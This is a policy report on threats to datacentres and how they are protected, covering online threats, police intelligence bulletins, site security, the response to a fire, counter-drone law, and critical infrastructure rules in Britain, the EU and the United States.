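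The Soufan Center, an American research group that studies political violence, has tried to track threats against datacentres. Its *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) warned that online threats of sabotage had multiplied over the previous year, but gave no figures. In May 2026 the group described the number of violent comments as small but growing, and found some of the most threatening language in arguments about local planning decisions.

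For *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), the Soufan Center collected posts about datacentres, mainly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers gathered some by hand and others with software that searched for combinations of keywords. They found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence.

These were a small fraction of posts opposing datacentres, and they came in short bursts. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, and a small minority were against councillors, planning officials or companies. The less credible posts tended to combine a word such as "arson" or "kill" with a vague target such as "a data center" or "everyone involved", so by the standards of threat assessment, most of the people who wrote them had not even chosen a target.

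The counts describe what people write, but they are a poor measure of danger. The Soufan Center has not published the total number of posts, so nobody can calculate what share were threats or whether that share is rising. Hundreds of posts could come from a few dozen people. The search will have missed some threats disguised with emojis and deliberate misspellings, and it will have caught a lot of jokes. The researchers thought that most uses of "luigi-ed", slang for killing someone, were not credible. But Moreno-Gama had reportedly used a version of it too, and the word alone would not have distinguished him from people who were joking.

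Posts opposing datacentres rose sharply from April 2026. Much of the increase followed news stories, including a widely shared one in May about brown tap water near a Meta datacentre in Georgia. If ten times as many people discuss a subject, the number of threats may rise tenfold even if people are no angrier on average.

Some of the posts may not come from Americans. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Axios, 2026) reports that X said in August it had identified 200,000 accounts in an inquiry into suspected Chinese influence operations, and that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy. The posts it describes were about electricity bills and greedy operators, not violence. Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI datacentre built locally, according to a Gallup figure quoted by the Soufan Center, and 200 accounts can't explain that. But they are another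 reason not to treat each post as the view of a real resident.

A threat can do harm even if nobody intends to carry it out. In May 2026 Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned because of death threats about a huge datacentre project. Her board had voted against rezoning farmland for it, but construction went ahead after a legal settlement. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, told Newsweek that officials like her have public home addresses and no security, and are "almost entirely invisible" to counter-terrorism agencies. A small town's police may be the only people who see threats against its officials.

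### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose police used a computer program to look for people planning violence by screening the posts of everyone in a region who opposes datacentres. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 100,000 people oppose datacentres and five of them are planning violence. The program flags 90% of the people planning violence and only 1% of the others, which is probably much better than any real program could manage.

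The program flags four or five of the five planners (90%) and about 1,000 of the other 99,995 people (1%). Police now have a list of just over 1,000 people, of whom roughly 1 in 220 is planning violence. If checking each person takes ten hours, six officers will need a year to check everyone, and an attack may happen before they reach the person planning it.

The screen performs badly because people planning violence are so rare. Even a small error rate produces many mistakes across nearly 100,000 people. Half the names on the list would be planners only if the screen wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent person in 22,000.

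A second check can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly listed. Suppose officers look for a specific target and signs of preparation, and this check keeps 80% of the planners on the list but only 1% of the others. About four planners and ten other people remain, so more than one in four is planning an attack. However, the second check also misses one planner, on average. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true in practice. For example, both could wrongly flag an angry campaigner who photographs a datacentre's fence.

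This is why a call from a relative is valuable. The caller has often already seen the preparations, and has usually judged them from years of knowing the person. Callers make mistakes too, and some act out of spite, but each call gives police one case to examine instead of a thousand.

### What American intelligence agencies wrote about opponents

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. The documents show officials turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists", according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. In one document, analysts in New York warned that AI could lead within five years to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and violence. Tom's Hardware thought the analysts seemed to group different ideologies, ordinary worries and online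 trolling together.

A Virginia bulletin warned that anti-government extremists might watch technology sites to prepare attacks. Critics objected that lawful protesters also do things the documents list as suspicious, such as taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* quotes Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and said they let officers see what they want to see.

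Analysts sometimes warn of attacks on little evidence. In December 2025 Philadelphia's fusion centre wrote in a bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI datacentres, and it had "medium confidence" that sites in the region could face physical or cyber threats. It had no specific information about a plan to attack any of them. The analysts relied on news reports, a journal article and Homeland Security's reports on public sources, and cited people on an anti-capitalist blog and elsewhere who talked of burning datacentres down. They also expected opposition to take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", which lists a crime alongside constitutionally protected activity. The Intercept published the bulletin, but The Philadelphia Inquirer could not independently verify it (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social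 media suggest data centers*, 2026).

The police have a reasonable case for writing such reports. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesperson in Philadelphia, said analysts routinely read public information to spot threats to many kinds of target, and that their assessments do not treat lawful speech as criminal. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. Four months after the Philadelphia bulletin, attackers targeted a councillor and an AI executive, though neither attack was in Philadelphia or on a datacentre. The police would have faced fair criticism if they had never considered that such attacks might happen.

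Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin an attempt to demonise community opposition. According to Computing, the White House had told agencies earlier in the year to look harder at movements hostile to American institutions, capitalism or Christianity. That instruction gives analysts a reason to find extremism among people who criticise large companies, which makes his suspicion easier to understand.

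The disagreement over reconnaissance is the hardest to resolve. Pendley drew a map of his target, so police can't ignore someone who studies a datacentre's entrances. But residents also photograph building sites to complain about noise, and reporters photograph them for work. A guard can ask such a person what they are doing, and officers can check whether the same person has made threats or bought weapons. If they find nothing else, it is sensible to delete the report. A fusion centre that keeps it and shares it with agencies across the country may leave an innocent person with a record they don't know about and can't correct.

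In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had violated the privacy of John Catt, a 94-year-old peace campaigner with no record of violence, by keeping notes in a domestic extremism database about the protests he attended. A British force that recorded who came to meetings about a datacentre would risk the same ruling.

American law also limits when police can arrest someone for what they write. Someone who writes "burn the datacentres" has usually committed no crime, because the First Amendment protects even a call for violence unless the speaker intends it to cause immediate lawbreaking and it is likely to do so. It does not protect a serious threat against a particular person. Police can read public posts of either kind, but they would have no grounds for an arrest over most of the posts the Soufan Center found.

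### The risk of driving people to violence

Veilleux-Lepage argued in April 2026 that treating lawful opponents of AI as a security threat may cause violence. If campaigners find officers watching their meetings, some may conclude that peaceful protest is pointless, and a few of them may turn to sabotage. The Counter Extremism Project agrees and adds that blanket suspicion makes it harder to identify the few people preparing an attack.

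The direct evidence for this argument is weak. The argument comes from the same theoretical study as the accountability gap, and no suspect in the three plots is known to have blamed the policing of datacentre protests. Pendley was angry at the government, and Early was angry at Musk and Trump.

Better evidence comes from other conflicts. The criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Attacks more often increased than fell afterwards, and only one measure, a large military operation in 1972, seemed to deter them. Those measures included detention without trial and the killing of suspects. A bulletin that most protesters never see is far milder, so any effect on protesters would probably be much smaller. Arrests at public meetings, which Computing has reported in California and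 New Jersey, are more visible and might have more effect.

The argument also depends on whether people think peaceful methods work. Opponents in Saline Township have reason to doubt it, since the datacentre went ahead after the board voted no. Opponents have won elsewhere. New York has paused construction of the largest datacentres statewide, voters in Monterey Park, California, have banned datacentres from the city, and voters in Festus, Missouri, replaced every councillor up for re-election after the council approved one. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, violence should be less likely in these places than in Saline. Nobody has yet made the comparison, and with so few attacks it would be hard to learn much from it.

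Police can decide whom to investigate without settling this question. A force that leaves lawful campaigners alone loses little, because nearly all the names it would have collected would be false alarms, and it has more officers free to respond when a relative reports a concern about someone.

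## Guarding a site and responding to an attack

Some attackers tell nobody what they are planning, so a datacentre also needs protective security, meaning measures that make an attack harder or limit the damage. These measures should deter attackers, detect those who come anyway, and delay them until help arrives. After that, the operator has to respond and recover.

### Deter, detect and delay

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre issued *Data centre security*, Britain's main published advice for datacentre owners, in February 2023, well before the recent attacks. It describes attempts to disrupt a datacentre as less likely than attempts to steal or degrade its data. That may still be true if every hack is counted, but an operator who relied on it today might spend too little on preventing fires.

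Attackers usually study a site before they strike. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends making that research difficult and making the site look well defended. Owners should also speak to planning officials early, so that sensitive details don't appear on public planning websites. Too much secrecy can prevent residents from objecting to a project, because they first need to know about its noise, water use and generator fumes. An owner can publish figures for these without publishing the building's layout.

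Staff may notice someone studying the site weeks before cameras and sensors detect an intruder. NPSA's See, Check and Notify course teaches employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. A receptionist who asks a stranger "Can I help you?" may deter a saboteur, and the question is harmless if the stranger is only lost.

Fences and locked doors delay an intruder, but the delay helps only after someone has detected the intruder. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cross the fence and eight more to get through the doors to a server hall, and police take nine minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm as the intruder starts to cross, police arrive with a minute to spare. If the barriers are the same but the first alarm is on the building's door, police arrive a minute too late.

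Delaying attackers helps much less against arson. Someone who wants to burn equipment near a fence needs only moments, so protection depends on how quickly a guard or an automatic system can put the fire out. A guard quickly put out a fire at the Vilnius datacentre in October 2026.

Detecting a spy matters more than slowing them down, because a spy succeeds by copying something and leaving unnoticed. NPSA recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. At an AI company, that would mean starting with the machines that hold the model weights. These inner layers also work against insiders, who already have passes to get through the gate.

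Owners have to plan what to do if these measures fail. NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre advise them to have separate communications routes, more than one source of power, and enough guards, engineers and managers to keep a response going. They give the example of a fire in March 2021 that destroyed one of four datacentres on the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged another. The company told its customers, who included the French government, to activate their own recovery plans. Some customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere lost it permanently.

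### Help from the police and the FBI

Owners in Britain can get advice from the police's Counter Terrorism Security Advisors, who work with businesses, councils and other emergency services. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Protect* says this work is particularly important in crowded places such as shopping centres and stadiums. A datacentre has few people in it, so it will probably be a lower priority unless the owner asks for help or the police learn of a threat. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 also focuses on places where people gather, and will require many public venues to prepare for an attack if at least 200 people may be there.

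The advisers can't require an owner to buy a better fence. NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a summary for senior managers, makes the operator responsible for securing the perimeter and the building.

The FBI has increased its contact with US datacentre owners about both physical and digital threats. An agent can warn an owner about a suspect, and a guard's report of an odd visitor may fit a case the FBI already has. But on 29 April 2026 experts told a House subcommittee that the federal government needed to do more to prevent attacks, according to Bloomberg Government. Industry specialists also want companies to rehearse the loss of a datacentre.

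Local responders will probably reach a fire at a datacentre before the FBI does. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need a say in planning, and that the industry should help them plan and train. The need is greatest in rural areas. *Data centre backlash and the risks for police*, a briefing from ANZPAA, the policing advisory agency for Australia and New Zealand, warns that developers favour rural land and the edges of cities, where police are most thinly spread.

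A company could pay for training and radios that a small police force can't afford. But the same officers may have to police a protest against the company, and the protesters will have reason to doubt that the officers are neutral. Joint exercises and site plans carry less of this risk than paying for officers.

ANZPAA also recommends that councillors and planning officials have a named police contact, especially just after a controversial decision. This would cost very little.

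### What guards may do, and when armed police come

In England and Wales, a guard can tell trespassers to leave and use reasonable force to remove those who refuse. Like any other citizen, a guard can arrest someone they catch committing a crime that the Crown Court could try, such as arson or burglary, if no police officer can get there in time to prevent injury, damage or escape. Aggravated trespass is too minor for a citizen's arrest. Guards could therefore hold a man lighting a fire, but they would normally have to either remove protesters sitting in front of a digger or wait for the police.

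American guards' powers depend on state law, and many states let licensed guards carry guns.

In Britain, commanders send armed police if officers may have to protect themselves or others from someone who has a gun or another potentially lethal weapon, or who is otherwise exceptionally dangerous. A fire alone isn't enough, so a guard who has seen a weapon should say so at the start of the call. In the London Bridge attack of 2017, armed officers shot the three attackers within eight minutes of the first emergency call. Armed officers might take much longer to reach a datacentre in the countryside.

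### Dedicated police

No government appears to have assigned dedicated police to AI sites, though one could have done so without announcing it. Some former American officials and industry specialists told Bloomberg Government that datacentres should perhaps be guarded more like nuclear plants. In Britain, following that model would mean using an armed police force like the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which guards nuclear sites and is funded largely by the industry. American nuclear plants use private armed guards. The federal nuclear regulator decides what kind of attack the plants must be able to resist and tests them with mock assaults.

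Copying the British model at every datacentre would be impractical. A week has 168 hours, and an officer might spend 32 of them on guard after leave, sickness and training. Keeping four officers on duty day and night would take 21 officers per site. Britain has roughly 500 datacentres, so guarding them all would take more than 10,000 armed officers, while the police forces of England and Wales have only about 6,000.

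The risk at most datacentres doesn't justify posting officers at the gate. Terrorists who damaged a nuclear reactor might spread radiation over a wide area, whereas a datacentre fire usually produces smoke and interrupts service. Officers are easier to justify at the few sites that hold the most capable models or run essential government systems, though officers at the gate can't stop a hacker or a bribed technician.

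Instead, the government can temporarily move armed officers or soldiers to a site. In 2017 it deployed troops to guard key places so that armed police could go elsewhere. This would suit a datacentre facing a specific threat, if someone had planned for it.

### A fire at night

Suppose a camera at a datacentre on the edge of an English town shows flames beside the battery building at 2.10 a.m. Two technicians are inside the main hall. The tenants include an AI company and a hospital.

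The guard rings 999 and asks for the fire service and the police. The call handler needs to know what is burning, how many people are inside, which gate the crews should use and whether the guard has seen anyone running away. The guard has noticed a hooded person filming the flames. Chasing them would leave nobody watching the cameras, so the guard gives the call handler a description instead, gets the technicians out and wakes the duty engineer.

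Two unarmed officers arrive ten minutes later. They check that everyone is safe, keep the road clear for fire engines and send the description to other patrols. They also have to consider whether the attacker is still there or has left a second device. If they suspect a bomb, firefighters may have to pull back until specialists have checked the site.

British emergency services train their commanders to meet near the scene, share information and agree a plan. The fire commander runs the firefighting. The site's duty engineer should join the commanders, because a datacentre is unusually hard to switch off. Cutting the mains can leave the equipment live, because the backup batteries and generators take over. Somebody who knows the site has to isolate each source and confirm it is dead before crews use water nearby.

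The fire service in Strasbourg later reported that crews had met electrical arcs and that cutting the power took about three hours.

The batteries are a further hazard. When one lithium-ion cell overheats, it can heat the next until the whole rack burns, giving off toxic gases that can also explode. Water cools the cells, but a battery may reignite hours or days later. In September 2025 an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government datacentre burned for about 22 hours and led to the shutdown of 647 public systems. FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of American fire chiefs expected datacentres to change their department's planning.

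### The cordon and the question of terrorism

Police put an outer cordon around the area, and firefighters control a smaller one around the fire. An officer at the entrance records everyone who goes in. The outer cordon should include the attacker's likely escape route, because a dropped glove or lighter may be better evidence than anything in the burnt building.

By 4 a.m. the local detective in charge has to decide whether to call the regional counter-terrorism unit. The fire might still be an accident, and nobody has claimed responsibility. But the figure was filming, as hired saboteurs often do. The detective should call without waiting for a claim, because within two days the attacker may have left the country. If the cause turns out to be a faulty battery, specialist officers will only have lost a few hours' sleep.

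Counter Terrorism Policing decides whether to take over the case. It would look at the target, the method, any online statement, similar attacks elsewhere and intelligence that the local force can't see. It doesn't need to announce its suspicions. Publicly calling the fire terrorism may frighten people and give a small group the attention it wants, so police often say only that they are keeping an open mind.

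The decision also matters to the operator, because in a terrorist investigation police can formally close off an area for up to 14 days and extend this to 28. Anyone who ignores an order to leave, including the datacentre's own staff, commits an offence.

### Evidence on the operator's own systems

Detectives will want the datacentre's camera footage, door records, visitor lists and exact alarm times, which may help them identify the arsonist. They should ask for these on the first night, because the recorder may be in the burning building and many cameras overwrite old footage after a few weeks. They should also ask for footage from the days before the fire, in case the arsonist came to look at the site.

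An insider may have helped, perhaps by telling the attackers when the guards changed shift. An officer should therefore watch while an employee copies the records, and take a hash of each copy, as investigators do after a hack.

The operator can volunteer its own footage, and data protection law allows this when it helps the police investigate a crime. But if detectives think they need the AI company's records, for example because a former employee is a suspect, they should go to that company or to a court, not to the operator. Seizing a shared server could cut off the hospital and would probably reveal nothing about who lit the fire.

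### Keeping the scene or restoring the service

The fire is out by midday. The main hall is undamaged but has no power, and the hospital's staff are working on paper. The operator wants engineers inside at once, but detectives want nobody to touch the battery building. They have to rule out an electrical fault, which the arsonist's lawyer will otherwise blame for the fire.

Police can often preserve evidence and let repairs begin by releasing the site in stages. They search and photograph a route to the main hall, let named engineers use it with an escort, and keep the battery building sealed. The engineers might connect temporary power from the undamaged side. They write down everything they move, so that investigators don't later mistake a repair for sabotage.

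The choice is harder if engineers can only restore power by working in the burnt room. If patients are in danger, their safety comes first, and investigators may have to scan the room, take samples and let the engineers in sooner than they would like. If the hospital has a working backup elsewhere, restoring power can wait. Police can't judge this unless the operator knows which tenants provide urgent services and which of them have backups, so operators should find out before a fire.

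The detective decides when to release the scene, and the fire commander advises on whether it is safe. The operator then chooses which systems to restart first. Full recovery may take far longer than the investigation, because a large replacement power transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

### What American police may do about drones

The US defence act for 2026 gave state and local police legal authority to detect, jam, seize or bring down drones. Until then, in most cases only federal agencies had this authority. A police officer who intercepted a drone's signals could have broken wiretapping law, and one who shot a drone down could have broken the law against destroying aircraft. The SAFER SKIES part of the act removes these obstacles for trained officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*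 (2026).

Officers can earn a certificate for detecting drones and warning their pilots by taking a free online course and a test. A second certificate, for bringing drones down, requires a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, with priority for cities hosting the football World Cup. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so about one in 400 had an officer trained there.

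An officer with the second certificate must still meet the conditions in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, the regulation that governs these powers. The particular drone must pose a credible threat. Earlier flights over the same site can support that judgement but can't justify action on their own. The officer has to use the least disruptive method that will work, and must not act if falling debris or interference would be more dangerous than the drone. Officers can't count activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat, so they can't act against a drone just because it is filming a datacentre for a news report.

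Police can use these powers to protect critical infrastructure, and a senior official in the police agency decides whether a property qualifies. A sheriff could decide to protect a datacentre without waiting for the federal government to list it. For a site that needs continuing protection, the agency can approve a plan lasting up to a year. The agency must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of switching on equipment that can bring down drones.

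The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, has waived some of its rules for approved counter-drone systems. The mobile phone industry's trade group, CTIA, has asked it to reconsider, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that the ruling conflicts with the commission's own interpretation of jamming. The police powers expire on 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews them (FCC, 2026).

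In November 2026 federal agencies signed a memorandum on stopping unauthorised drones without putting civilians at risk. Vincent linked it to a recent surge in drone flights over sensitive sites (*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026).

### What operators still may not do

An American datacentre operator isn't allowed to jam a drone, take over its controls or shoot it down. A sheriff can't give these powers to a company's hired guards either, because the police regulation excludes contractors. The operator can watch the drone with cameras, listen for it with microphones or track it by radar, although a radar may need a radio licence.

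The law is less clear about sensors that pick up a drone's own radio signals. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026) that the regulation could discourage companies from using these sensors. It wants the government to confirm that a company may collect a drone's position and speed if it doesn't intercept private communications.

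The request seems reasonable, because another part of the government plans to ask something similar of companies. In May the FAA proposed letting infrastructure owners apply for limits on drone flights over their sites. Applicants would have to be able to receive Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate for drones, and describe drone flights near the site over the previous two years. But Crenshaw and Roberti point out that an attacker is the pilot least likely to broadcast the signal.

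### Should private owners be able to bring drones down?

In April 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would give some private owners powers like those of the police. Owners, their security staff and their contractors could disable or destroy a drone that posed a credible threat, provided they had completed federal training and used approved equipment. The bill would authorise $250 million in grants for 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. The owners' powers would end on 30 September 2031.

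The bill might not benefit datacentres, which it doesn't mention. The homeland security secretary would choose which high-risk sites to cover, and would have to include nuclear power stations, key substations, transformer stations and grid control centres. The secretary could add datacentres, or could cover the substation that feeds a datacentre but not the datacentre itself.

The best argument for the bill is that a drone can reach a site before police do. A drone flying at 50 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 72 seconds, and few police could arrive in that time, so the police powers are of little use at a datacentre unless trained officers are already there. CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* also describes a drone that crashed near a Pennsylvania substation in 2020. Federal investigators thought somebody had modified it to damage electrical equipment,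 the first known case of its kind in the United States.

Civil liberties groups and some aviation organisations object that poorly regulated countermeasures could create new risks to privacy. Guards could also mistake harmless objects for hostile drones and use a jammer near an airport. In late 2024 thousands of people reported mysterious drones over New Jersey, and federal agencies concluded that many were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft or stars. The bill would shield guards and owners from lawsuits and prosecution over authorised actions unless they were grossly negligent or committed deliberate misconduct, which would give them less reason to be cautious.

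A company also has interests that police shouldn't have. It may want to stop campaigners from filming its generators or its water use. Training can teach a guard that filming isn't a threat, but the guard still works for a company that may want it stopped.

Congress could start by making clear that owners may detect drones, then let trained police at a few high-risk sites bring them down. Giving private guards that power would be easier to justify once several years of police reports showed how often officers used it and what went wrong. Cotton's bill remains a proposal. The Senate sent it to its homeland security committee on the day he introduced it, and the committee is not known to have voted on it.

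### Drones in Britain and Europe

In Britain, jamming a drone's signal is an offence, and destroying a drone can be a serious crime because the law treats it as an aircraft. A datacentre operator can do little more than track the drone and call the police. Under a 2021 law, police can order a pilot to land a drone and, in some circumstances, can search for and seize it. Senior officers can also authorise interference with its controls. The government can ban flights over particular places, as it has around prisons and nuclear sites.

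In October 2025 ministers announced plans to let troops shoot down drones over military bases, but this would not help a commercial datacentre. Elsewhere in Europe, governments have begun to consider giving utilities and infrastructure companies more power to bring down drones themselves. Officials fear that drones could cut off electricity to millions of people, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

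### Protecting the homes next door

A second American bill is more directly about datacentres, but would give nobody new powers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose district includes part of Northern Virginia's datacentre cluster, introduced it in the House on 7 May 2026. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give CISA 180 days to identify which datacentres the government should treat as critical infrastructure. CISA would have to consider the datacentres' power and water supplies, especially overhead power lines and substations, and the risks of building datacentres near homes. The homeland security secretary would then send Congress a strategy for defending the datacentres and protecting their neighbours.

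The bill doesn't say what that protection would involve. A useful strategy might cover the distance between batteries and houses, warnings about smoke, and who tells residents to leave. It wouldn't help officials such as Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councillor whose home was targeted because of a vote rather than its location.

Subramanyam's bill includes no money for police, fire crews or residents. The House referred it to the Homeland Security Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither is known to have acted on it.

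## What critical infrastructure status changes

Subramanyam's bill would require American officials to decide which datacentres are critical infrastructure. Britain gave its datacentres that status as a group in 2024, and the European Union regulates most commercial ones under its network security law. Governments use the status mainly to organise help for operators and to decide who has to meet security rules, and it doesn't provide police guards.

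### The British designation

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the government now classed datacentres as critical national infrastructure. According to Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*, a system qualifies if losing it could do major harm to essential services, national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Ministers apply this test as a matter of policy, so Kyle didn't need a vote in Parliament. A minister later said that datacentres are a sub-sector of communications (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

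The status covers datacentres and the cloud companies that use them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. Officials had already individually designated some sites that held sensitive data. Not every datacentre in a critical sector is itself critical, since one that served only a single chain of clothes shops could close for a week without endangering anybody.

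Kyle promised a team of senior officials who would watch for threats to datacentres, give operators priority access to the security agencies, and coordinate access to the emergency services after an incident. Critical sites are also exempt from the planned power cuts that grid operators impose when electricity runs short, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2025).

If a fire cut off a hospital's systems, the team could warn health officials. If someone had also hacked the alarms, the team could bring in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Local commanders would still decide how many officers and fire engines to send.

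The government also claimed that the new status would deter cyber criminals. The House of Commons Library quotes a law firm that found the promise of protection from cyber attacks "somewhat optimistic", because designation alone placed no new requirements on operators. The law firm seems right, since designation gives ransomware gangs no reason to spare a company and may lead them to expect it to pay sooner.

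Eighteen months after the announcement, the UK government's *Data centres* acknowledged that the industry still had "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced a bill to create those requirements in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). On 24 November MPs considered the Lords' changes and rejected one by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords were due to reconsider the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, ministers will have to make further regulations before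 any datacentre has to comply.

The bill extends 2018 regulations that already apply to industries such as energy and water. It covers datacentres that supply at least one megawatt of power to their computers. The threshold is ten megawatts if a company runs the datacentre solely for its own IT. Large AI sites are far above both thresholds. Sites run by the intelligence agencies, or handling secret government data, are exempt.

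The higher threshold may exclude some important sites. To show why regulation is needed, the UK government cites the July 2022 heatwave, when two datacentres serving an NHS trust failed and most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down. If the trust ran the datacentres only for itself, they would probably have been too small to meet the threshold, though the trust would still have had duties as a healthcare provider under the existing regulations.

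Covered operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems and keep their services running. They would register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could inspect sites, interview staff and demand information. Ten companies control two thirds of the industry's live capacity, so Ofcom could oversee most of it by regulating just those ten.

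It is not yet clear whether "appropriate" measures will include physical security, such as better fencing. The government plans a code of practice, and it may make regulations on physical as well as cyber resilience. Without these, an operator could argue that the bill is mainly about computer security and spend its money on that.

### Reporting and fines under the bill

An operator would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, such as a fire, and a fuller report within 72 hours of discovering it. The NCSC would receive both.

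The reporting duty also covers incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't, and interruptions of service in which no computer system was attacked. The operator of a British site would therefore probably have to report an attempted arson like the one in Vilnius, even if a guard put the fire out in time. These reports go to the regulator and the NCSC, so the operator still has to call the police separately.

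After the full report, the operator would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them. Customers may mistake a real warning for a scam, since both often ask people to change a password. Business Quarter reports a sensible suggestion from Exclaimer, an email software company, that operators agree with customers beforehand how they will send such warnings.

Failing to report an incident or to meet the security duties could bring a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025). Less serious breaches could bring up to £10 million or 2%. The current maximum is £17 million, which the government admits can be less than the cost of complying for many large companies. The new maximum would be higher only for companies with a turnover above £425 million, because 4% of that is £17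 million.

For the biggest technology companies, 4% of worldwide turnover would be billions of pounds. But the government intends to define "turnover" so that a fine is proportionate to the services a company provides in Britain, which could make it much smaller. That definition will come in later regulations.

Singapore has gone further by requiring licences. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the country's 70 datacentres will need one under a bill passed in October. The regulator can fine companies up to a million Singapore dollars or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

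British ministers have changed their minds about mentioning AI in the bill. In February 2026 a minister rejected special reporting rules for AI because singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment deals with AI as a cause of attacks, and a datacentre would have the same duties whether it housed AI chips or payroll records.

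### Why the list of critical sites is secret

The British government publishes the sectors it considers critical but not the sites. Many datacentres are easy to find from planning applications and company websites. The list of critical sites is still sensitive because it shows which buildings, out of several hundred, are the ones whose loss officials think would harm the country most.

A published list of critical datacentres would show attackers which sites matter most. Without it, they would have to find out who rents space in each building and which of those tenants have backups elsewhere, and even the operator may not know all of this. Successive versions of the list would also show which sites had become more important. The Freedom of Information Act lets officials withhold information when national security requires it.

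Ofcom's register under the new bill will be less revealing if it ever leaks. It has to include every commercial datacentre above one megawatt, so an entry shows that a site is fairly large but not whether a hospital or ministry depends on it.

Secrecy makes the government harder to hold to account. Residents can't find out whether the building next door is on the list, and journalists can't check whether ministers have protected the sites they consider most important. Keeping the list itself secret still seems justified, but hiding the general rules or the number of inspections isn't. The people who would respond to an attack, such as police control room staff, need to know which sites in their area are critical, and preferably whom to phone at night.

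### Two European directives

The European Union adopted two laws on essential services in December 2022. Both are directives, so each member state has to write the rules into its own law. NIS2 covers the security of networks and information systems. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, or CER, covers everything else that could stop an essential service, including sabotage, terrorism and floods.

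NIS2 applies automatically to most medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists, which include datacentre services and cloud computing. Under CER, each government has to pick out the individual organisations that its country depends on. The deadline for doing so was 17 July 2026. An organisation on that list normally has to:

- assess the risks to its service, natural and man-made;
- take measures to withstand them, such as fences, barriers and access controls;
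- identify sensitive jobs for which it may ask the authorities for background checks;
- report serious incidents, with a first notification within 24 hours.

Article 8 of CER exempts datacentre operators from all four duties, along with the rest of digital infrastructure, banking and financial markets. The EU made this exception because other laws already regulate these industries, and it didn't want to regulate companies twice for the same risk. A government can still name a datacentre company as a critical entity, and has to consider the sector in its national risk assessment. Member states may also impose stricter rules.

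NIS2 covers physical security as well as hacking, and companies must protect the "physical environment" of their systems. A 2024 EU regulation requires datacentre and cloud companies to control their perimeters, guard against fire and power failure, and check the backgrounds of some staff. Under the same regulation, they may have to report an intruder getting into a datacentre even if nothing breaks.

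The EU's NIS2 directive gives datacentres physical-security duties, but its purpose is to keep information systems working. A regulator whose staff are mostly computer specialists may inspect digital security more thoroughly than physical security. The directives also split responsibility for a single attack. If someone burned the power cables supplying a datacentre, CER could apply to the grid company, while NIS2 would apply to the datacentre.

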